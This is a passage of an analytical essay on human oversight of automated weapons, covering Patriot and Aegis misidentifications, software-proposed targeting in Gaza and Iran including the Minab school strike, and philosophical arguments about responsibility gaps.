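The first response to the Patriot accidents was to stop relying on the Patriot. After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. Getting permission could easily take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. Hawley writes that this in effect took the Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky that no more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

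The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This turns a veto rule into a consent rule and, if Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is correct, removes the trap the tactical director fell into. It would not have saved the Tornado, because that crew chose to launch. It might not have saved White either, because the operators were sure that a missile was coming and might well have consented if asked.

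Other proposed changes aimed to improve identification. The RAF board's superiors recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better sharing of the air picture. Two decades later, the forces had a newer IFF mode, but the *Gettysburg*'s displays sometimes failed to show it.

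The Army changed its Patriot training less than Hawley's team wanted. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argued in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a human controls a Patriot only if the decision to fire comes from "conscious problem solving", which requires expertise. The Army added scenarios like the 2003 accidents, taught trainees to question the computer's classification, and gave batteries extra oversight of their firing decisions. The team and the Army's air-defence school also tested a course built on repeated, deliberate practice with feedback, with positive results. Units could then buy more training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. It also kept moving soldiers to new posts before they could become proficient.

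Some evidence on how well the Army's changes worked is available, and it is discouraging. Hawley reported in 2011 that, according to the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, the Patriot had come to require more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. He thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong.

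The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the *Gettysburg* incident and has started 15 training initiatives, officials told reporters from TWZ and other outlets. They praised how quickly contractors now repair the software. Such repairs should make IFF failures rarer, but when one occurs, somebody still has to report it to the next watch at the change of shift. Operators who know about the fault then need to treat an unanswered challenge differently.

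## Approving targets proposed by software: Gaza and Iran

An officer reviewing a planned air strike usually has more time than a Patriot crew, which may have a minute to decide whether to fire at a possible incoming missile. The strike also goes ahead only if somebody approves it, so targeting decision-support systems should be easier to supervise than weapons that fire by themselves. But evidence from Gaza and Iran suggests that people approved targets so quickly, or on such poor information, that their approval provided little oversight.

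### From data to a proposed target

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, draws on satellites, drones, radars and other sensors, as well as written intelligence reports, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Image-recognition algorithms search the pictures and video for objects such as vehicles. The system combines these detections with existing records, such as a database of enemy bases, and shows the result on one display. An analyst or officer reviews each proposed target, and if commanders approve it, they assign an aircraft or missile to attack. The crew that fires may know little more about the target than its coordinates.

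Other systems score and rank people by how closely their data, such as phone use and contacts, resembles that of known members of an armed group. No particular score makes somebody a fighter, so commanders have to choose a cut-off. Lowering it produces more targets, but usually a larger share of them are wrong.

Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's algorithms detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm labourer called Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of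 a second review. If Barakat is telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was to conclude that the men in it were a threat, which the detection did not show.

Labels given to targets on the ground are generally hard to check. A reviewer may have no quick way to test a claim about people, such as whether a man belongs to Hamas or whether soldiers still use a building. An air-defence crew, by contrast, can sometimes disprove a label by watching how fast the object flies.

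### How approval becomes a formality

Approving a target means little when operators have too many to approve. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for Newsweek (O'Connor, 2026), reports that their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, which is about 400 a day after the first day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check that the targets were legitimate, and that mistakes would follow.

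The time spent on each target cannot be worked out from the number of strikes, because planners had prepared many targets beforehand. According to Washington Post reporting cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. The most rushed work may therefore have happened before the war started.

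Quotas have much the same effect as a shortage of time. An officer who has to deliver 100 targets by evening and rejects 30 must find another 30, so rejecting a target leaves the officer with more work than approving it.

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may have no independent evidence to check a proposed target against. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military used to analyse data. Merging them saves staff from copying information between screens and can expose contradictions. But an analyst who might have noticed that two databases disagreed about a building may now see only one answer. If the evidence attached to a proposed target comes from the same record that produced the proposal, a reviewer who reads it can confirm only that the software copied the record correctly.

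False information can also enter before the software proposes anything. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military started planning a response, but the report was false and AI had helped to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). A reviewer who found such a report in a target's file could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

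Outdated information is harder to spot because it was once true. Suppose that 2 per cent of the sites on a list of enemy bases pass into civilian use each year. If nobody rechecks the list for ten years, about 183 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong. Checking every site once a year would keep that number at 20 or below. A modern display can make the problem worse by placing a ten-year-old entry beside this morning's drone video without showing the reviewer how old the entry is.

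### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed account of people approving targets as a formality comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

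About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of these people and found that Lavender's output was correct about their links to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. According to Abraham's sources, the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why someone was on them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man, because Hamas's armed wing has no women.

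One person spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could finish in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending an hour on each would take more than 18 years of full-time work. The army could have assigned more reviewers or attacked fewer people, but it could not carefully review a list that long with the staff and time the officers describe.

The check on the target's sex could catch an error only if the person targeted was a woman. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, an officer who heard her voice would stop the attack, but the check would miss the error if he had given the phone to his brother. One of Abraham's sources said this kind of mistake happened often.

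The 90 per cent figure is a positive predictive value, so it already takes the base rate into account. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. But it applies only to the cut-off in use when the staff took the sample, and the officers said that the definition of a Hamas operative changed. When the definition was broader, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. For example, if a list of 20,000 names is 90 per cent correct and a lower cut-off adds 17,000 names that are only 60 per cent correct, the longer list is 76 per cent correct and contains 8,800 mistakes. A commander who still quotes the original 90 per cent is trusting the system too much, even though the figure came from a genuine test.

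Outdated information added to the danger. The army often attacked suspects at home, using another system called "Where's Daddy?" to alert it when a suspect entered his family's house. Some of Abraham's sources said the bombing could come hours after the alert, by which time the suspect might have left and only his family remained.

The Gospel, a separate system, proposes buildings as targets. Abraham had reported on it in +972 in November 2023, quoting a source who compared the work to a factory and said the army judged staff by how many targets they produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said before the war that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new target machine had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. One source said a person still looked at each of the Gospel's targets but did not need to spend long on it.

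The Israeli military disputes this account. In its reply of April 2024, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. It said that its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it complies with international law and the military's own directives, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. It has said that the Gospel makes recommendations and that a human analyst's own identification should match them.

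Part of this reply is hard to reconcile with an Israeli officer's earlier public remarks. The head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. He described a machine-learning tool that starts with known members of a group and finds others who resemble them. He said that the unit had used it in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The rest of the reply may accurately describe the written procedures, but it omits how long the independent examination takes, and Abraham's sources were describing what they did rather than what the procedures required.

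Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, close to the limit of 15 or 20 that Abraham's sources had given for attacks on junior militants. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had continued to follow the law. In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a list of at least 1,000 school pupils due to sit exams had ended up in people's intelligence files, and that in some files it was the only incriminating evidence.

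In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health ministry had counted roughly 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17 per cent of the dead. The military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect. Even if correct, they are weak evidence of Lavender's accuracy. If one in ten of the men Lavender marked was innocent and strikes killed only marked men, fighters would make up 90 per cent of the dead. A share as low as 17 per cent must come mostly from other causes, such as the number of bystanders commanders were willing to kill, attacks that did not involve Lavender, and fighters whose names the army did not know.

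The officers' account seems to conflict with *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli military personnel were wary of a machine's recommendations. But the participants in that experiment were free to refuse them, whereas Abraham's officers described orders to adopt the list and constant pressure for more targets.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. It says three missiles struck the compound in quick succession and identifies the weapon as an American Tomahawk cruise missile. Airwars (2026), in an assessment updated in October, counts at least two missiles, at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded.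 O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children, while other counts are higher.

The American government has been slow to accept responsibility. Airwars notes that by June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of a Pentagon investigation. An official told the news agency that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor, so nearly everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to the press.

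The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of an IRGC compound, and US databases still listed it as a military facility, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base, and that it had gained a playground and sports markings years before the attack. Some intelligence analysts had noticed these changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

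The New York Times (2026) reported in March that President Trump made Iran's navy a top priority in the war, but that it had not historically been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries. That may explain why nobody had corrected an old entry for a site beside a naval target, but it does not explain why commanders attacked the site without having it checked again.

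The officials also blamed the way people used the software. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), investigators found that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting had all contributed to the strike. O'Connor, summarising several press reports, also lists ignored warnings. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reports that US personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

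Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. This can be true even if Maven recommended the school, because software that accurately repeats a wrong database entry is working as its makers intended. Several former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. But a targeting tool could also warn its users that an entry is ten years old or that recent images contradict it. Fault depends more on whether the Pentagon asked Palantir for such a warning than on whether the code ran correctly.

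The New York Times reported that Anthropic's Claude, one of the language models inside Maven, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). A US government legal brief states that the Pentagon also used Elon Musk's AI model Grok in Project Maven against Iran (Outlook India, *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*). In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

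In October David Petraeus, a retired American general, made the same point as Amodei, saying he believed that a human had made the final call at Minab. He is very likely right, but that leaves open what that person saw, how long they had to decide and whether they could have stopped the strike.

A newer model might not have caught the mistake. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran simulated targeting trials with Claude Opus 5.5. The model labelled a primary school in Iran a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This is a reason not to assume that adding a language model as a second reviewer would solve the problem. It is not evidence about what Claude did in February, because Opus 5.5 came out months after the strike.

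### Three explanations

People often blame automation bias for mistaken strikes of this kind, but two other explanations fit much of the same evidence. A military that chooses the wrong explanation will put its effort into a remedy that cannot work.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The file contained signs of the error, and a reviewer with the time and authority to reject the target approved it | Make reviewers check original evidence, and plant known errors among the targets to measure how many they catch |
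| Permissive rules | Orders allowed very short reviews, set quotas or accepted many civilian deaths, and reviewers obeyed them | Change the orders, the staffing and the limits on civilian harm |
| Bad data | Careful reviewers with the same file and plenty of time approve the target too | Recheck old records, display their age, and let an analyst's correction block a strike |

The last row suggests a test that investigators could run after any such attack. They would mix the original file, as the reviewer saw it, with files on real military sites and give them all to experienced analysts who do not know the outcome. If most of the analysts approve the target, the fault lies in the data, and more training in scepticism would not have saved the people there. If most reject it, investigators need to find out why the original reviewer did not. The system's logs should show how many seconds the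 reviewer spent on the file, which images they opened and how many other targets they handled that day. Comparing these records with the written orders would help show whether the reviewer deferred to the machine or did what the orders allowed.

An approval rate alone is poor evidence of how carefully reviewers check targets. A reviewer who approves 99 targets in 100 may be deferring to the software or may have a very accurate list. Supervisors can help distinguish the two by hiding errors among real proposals. If reviewers miss most of those errors, the review is a formality, even if the rules require a thorough check.

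Permissive rules best fit Abraham's account of Gaza. Officers had 20 seconds per name and orders to accept the list. Their approvals are weak evidence about human psychology, because the army had already decided that they should trust the machine. Automation bias may still have affected the commanders who relied on the 90 per cent figure after the cut-off had changed. Bad data also contributed, through the exam list and the late alerts from "Where's Daddy?", but an officer with time to read the file could have caught at least some of those errors. Showing Israeli analysts how often software is wrong would therefore do little if their orders stayed the same.

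The database used for the Minab strike was wrong, but press accounts leave open whether a careful reviewer would have caught the error. If the target file contained only the old images, a careful person could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike. If it also contained or linked to recent images showing the playground and separate entrances, somebody failed to look at them or had no time to. The reports of ignored warnings and of cuts to civilian-harm staff point to leaders' decisions, but if a warning never reached the reviewer, the fault would lie in how information moved between offices. The unpublished investigation could resolve most of this if it records what was in the file, who opened it and when.

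Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, and so do not get them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* objects that the Pentagon also has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A pause in the middle of a war would have serious drawbacks, but it is well justified when the fault may lie in a shared database, because other targets on the list could have the same error.

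Where a military keeps such records secret, outsiders have to compare totals. Shabibi examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's algorithms were introduced in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms had reduced civilian harm. The headline of his article states that harm increased. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the rules.

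## Who is responsible when the weapon errs: the responsibility gap and its critics

Most of the wrong attacks described so far resulted from a mistake that someone could be criticised for, even if nobody was held to account. An army had trained crews to trust a label that it had reason to doubt, for example, or an agency had left an old entry in a database. Some philosophers argue that weapons with more autonomy will also cause serious wrongs for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

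### Matthias on machines that learn

The term dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns while in use acts partly on rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot predict.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions.
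4. It is unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it within that specification takes responsibility for the results. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

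A machine that learns in use has no such fixed specification. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses this to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover acted on data it had gathered on Mars. Because such a machine learns by trial and error, it will make some errors that even a better programmer could not have prevented. Matthias does not think society could realistically give up such machines.

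Matthias's argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning after its owners have tested it. An armed force can avoid that by freezing the software before the tests. Nobody can simply read a frozen neural network's rules off its internal numbers, but testers can measure how often it goes wrong. Matthias anticipated this reply and rejected it. He wrote that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible for one. Much of the later debate is about whether he was right.

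### Sparrow on weapons that choose

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not mistaken them for fighters. It has full knowledge that they want to surrender and kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps to save the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to charge instead, and his answer has six steps:

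1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths, so it is wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.
2. The designers are not responsible, unless they were negligent, because they could neither predict nor control what an autonomous weapon would choose.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence such a weapon but do not determine its choice of target.
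4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not control but are too young to be responsible for them. He bases the comparison on this ability to choose, not on unreliability. A child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child could still choose to do something else.

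Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than people often assume. He accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon is like long-range artillery, and an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. He put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in this category. On his account, a Patriot that mistakes an aircraft for a missile creates no responsibility gap. A gap arises only when a machine chooses its own targets in some stronger sense, which he concedes remains "somewhat mysterious".

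He comes closer to the cases in Gaza and Iran in a brief remark about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label objects as friend or foe. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong. He leaves the question open, but it shows that giving a human the final decision does not settle who is responsible for it.

### Answering for a risk

Replying to Sparrow's argument about commanders, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) accepts in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that responsibility requires control, and asks what exactly a commander controls. He changes Sparrow's case so that the drone, on patrol with orders to attack legitimate targets, bombs the surrendering soldiers by mistake.

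Himmelreich says a commander controls an outcome if some order would reliably bring it about and, without that order, it would reliably not happen. By this test, the commander does not control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, since in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led it to attack someone else or nobody. But the commander does control a broader outcome, in which the drone is on patrol and may or may not bomb something. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controls the risk and can be responsible for taking it.

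This broader outcome is certain once the drone takes off, so controlling it means controlling the decision to launch. Sparrow never denied that commanders control that decision. He and Himmelreich disagree about whether launching a weapon that might go wrong is enough to make someone responsible when it does, and Himmelreich relies on examples to make his case. In one, a killer uses a machine that picks one of two victims at random. Nobody would excuse him just because chance chose the victim. In another, the head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head must explain the decision to the families and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one.

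The rescue is the better comparison, because a commander usually hopes that nobody will die wrongly and has a good reason for taking the risk. It supports a more modest conclusion than the killer case does, that the commander is answerable and must explain and justify the decision. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends on how large the risk was, what it was for and what precautions were available. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) doesn't weigh these factors when it argues that commanders can be blamed because they chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. Choice and foresight aren't enough for blame, since every driver can foresee a fatal accident and people blame only those who drove badly.

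Himmelreich does not say how improbable a disaster can be before a commander stops being responsible for it, or when a commander is blameworthy as well as answerable. Both questions matter a great deal in practice. He also assumes that the commander could have decided not to deploy the weapon. A battery officer ordered to leave the system in automatic mode had no such choice, so whoever gave the order has to justify the risk.

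Misplaced trust further complicates responsibility. A commander who hears that a weapon errs once in 10,000 uses, when it actually errs once in 100, has knowingly accepted only the smaller risk. The overtrust is a good excuse if the testers misled the commander, but a poor one if the commander never asked about the test conditions.

### Who sets the error rate

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, criticise Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller say there is no doubt that he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings by those children. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent to do it, and the same applies to giving it to a machine. This is a strong objection because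 it makes the weapon's limited judgement a reason to blame its owners rather than excuse them.

Simpson and Müller also consider people whom Sparrow left out. Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. An official checks the work, and drivers must obey the posted weight limit. If a seven-ton lorry breaks a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is at fault. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder and probably the inspector are at fault. But nobody is at fault if the bridge met a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps it away.

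Applied to weapons, this scheme makes governments responsible for setting and enforcing the standard, engineers for meeting it, and commanders for using the weapon only in the conditions it covers. Some wrongful deaths will occur even if everyone meets these responsibilities. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame for those deaths and call this the "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". The makers may still owe compensation, as a drug company may owe it to a patient who suffers a known but rare side effect.

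They think such a gap is acceptable only if a force with autonomous weapons exposes civilians to a lower risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and keeps that risk as low as is technologically feasible.

How a policy distributes risk matters, as well as how many deaths it prevents. Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 are likely to die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Only about 11 people would die, but the policy sacrifices some people's safety for that of others. Another policy removes the risk for 10 million people and cuts it to 1 in a million for the other 10 million. About 10 people would die and nobody would be worse off, although one group would gain more. Simpson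 and Müller compare autonomous weapons to the second policy, because they remove soldiers from danger and could also make enemy civilians safer.

These conditions concern the total risk from military operations, so even a weapon more accurate than soldiers fails the first if its owners attack much more often. Average risk can also fall while one group's risk rises. If a drone is very accurate except in one farming district, where its software mistakes tractors for missile launchers, the people of that district are in the position of the unlucky million, even if civilian deaths fall overall.

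Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to prove. Engineers know how to set a reasonable standard for a bridge, but people still dispute whether anyone can set one for AI that behaves unpredictably. The objection is much weaker for a ship's gun with a long record than for a drone searching a town.

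If a reliable standard exists, Simpson and Müller have a stronger argument than Matthias about statistics. We can use an error rate to judge whether the people who fielded the weapon took a reasonable risk, even though it cannot show who is to blame for a particular death. A parent who gives a child a well-tested medicine is in a very different moral position from one who gives an untested medicine, even if both children suffer the same reaction.

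### Whether someone must always be to blame

Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for deaths in war because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and because grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided on the attack and why. He also argues that war crimes would go unpunished if nobody could identify those responsible. He accepts that blameless accidents happen in any war and objects only to weapons that make them typical.

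Sparrow's premise is persuasive if it means that somebody must be able to explain the death and justify the decision behind it, as the commander in Himmelreich's account can. It is much less plausible if it means that somebody must deserve punishment, since artillery has always killed some people without anyone being at fault. Sparrow needs the stronger meaning for his conclusion, but his points about respect and the relatives of the dead mainly support the weaker one.

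Others reject Sparrow's premise that someone must be responsible for everything done in a conflict, or try to satisfy it in another way. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome. Champagne and Tonkens accept the premise in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, but propose that a person of high standing could take "blank check" responsibility for the weapon's actions in advance. A general who did so would have a strong reason to demand proper tests. However, agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, and an ambitious officer might sign without any real power over the weapon.

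The premise that machines cannot be responsible is less controversial, though *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues against it. Even if a machine could deserve blame, the people who bought it, tested it and sent it into battle would still need scrutiny.

### Four kinds of gap

Much of this disagreement is about what "responsibility" means. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, and that some can occur with software that does not learn. The examples in the table apply their scheme to weapons.

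| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everybody took proper care, but the weapon still hit an airliner |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to others | An officer approved a target but cannot say why the software proposed it |
| Public accountability | An explanation from officials to the public | A ministry cannot explain a strike because a contractor keeps the software secret |
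| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Soldiers know the law but lack the training to resist pressure to misuse a new weapon |

Matthias and Sparrow write about culpability, while Himmelreich is mainly concerned with answerability, which is close to "moral accountability" in the table. All three could be right about the same attack, because a commander may owe an explanation for a death without deserving blame for it. Simpson and Müller likewise separate blame from the duty to compensate.

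The practical remedies differ too. Opening a contractor's software to inspectors might close a gap in public accountability, but it would not make anyone guilty of an unlucky error. Better training would help people take active responsibility before an attack, but it would not explain an attack that had already happened.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap of its own. He disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who think they can bridge the gap. In a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, he writes that people hold others to account partly because they want "to see that the future is better than the past". On this view, it can make sense to demand answers from a commander or a manufacturer after an error that neither could have prevented, because the answers may prevent the next one. Tigard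 is right that people can still hold others to account in this way when weapons are autonomous. But this doesn't answer Sparrow's worry about punishment, because an inquiry can teach useful lessons even if it punishes the wrong person.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap, in the strict sense of a gap in culpability, exists only when nobody did anything seriously wrong. Far more often, people did something wrong, but either nobody is blamed or somebody else is.

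Responsibility gets lost when many people each contribute a little, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. In a case like Minab, an analyst who spotted the school might have failed to correct the database, an agency might have put its staff on other work, a company might have built a display that hid the age of the records, and an officer might have approved the target without looking further. Each could truthfully say that the attack would not have happened without the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies had this problem long before AI, but that AI adds people to the chain and makes it harder to see what each did.

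Several small faults still amount to fault, though people sometimes mistake them for a responsibility gap because in both cases nobody answers for the deaths. An armed force can address this in advance by naming one official who must recheck each database entry and another who must sign for every known defect. An official who fails to do so then has a specific failure to explain.

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame wrongly falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *Meaningful human command (2023)* applies the idea to a "cooked" soldier, someone sane and well-meaning whom a complex information system has put in an impossible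 position. This soldier differs from the "bad apple", who knows the rules and breaks them, and from the "mad apple", who has lost the ability to tell what to do.

Formal punishment is a poor measure of how much blame operators receive. The armed forces disciplined few operators after the real shootdowns, but the press can still blame an operator, as can an inquiry that looks only at the last few minutes before the weapon fired. If an inquiry excuses the operator and then stops, the people who designed the system and wrote the orders also escape scrutiny.

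Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an interface puts between a person and the act of killing. An officer who clicks on a symbol in a list may never see the people it stands for. This buffer can make the officer feel hardly responsible when approving a strike, even though other people may put most of the blame on the officer afterwards, as in the moral crumple zone.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers commanders a greater danger than runaway machines, because commanders may use AI as an excuse to give up their responsibility for judgement. If so, talk of a responsibility gap could do harm by giving them that excuse before anyone has established that the gap exists.

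### How people assign blame

People's sense of responsibility may depend more on their place in the chain of command than on whether they command a machine or a human. In an experiment with about 40 people, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* compared giving orders with only passing them on. Participants rated their responsibility for the outcome at 82 per cent on average when they commanded a robot, 81 per cent when they commanded a human, and 56 per cent when they only passed orders to a human. An officer who approves a software-generated list of targets for someone else to attack may feel more like an intermediary than a commander, though the experiment did not test that arrangement.

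Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, ran an experiment based on Sparrow's thought experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read that a general had sent an aircraft to attack a factory and that its pilot had bombed surrendering soldiers instead. Some read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI. All participants then rated how wrong the act was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

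Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. Sparrow had written that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants were willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This suggests that the public could let commanders off too lightly. But participants had read that the AI was "fully capable of taking its own decisions", which probably encouraged them to blame it. The bombing was also a deliberate crime, and people might judge a computer quite differently if it had simply confused an airliner with a missile.

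Other findings are mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study in which people held an autonomous car less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it. It also describes an experiment about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. If real pilots expect the same reaction, they have a reason to launch the strike when in doubt.

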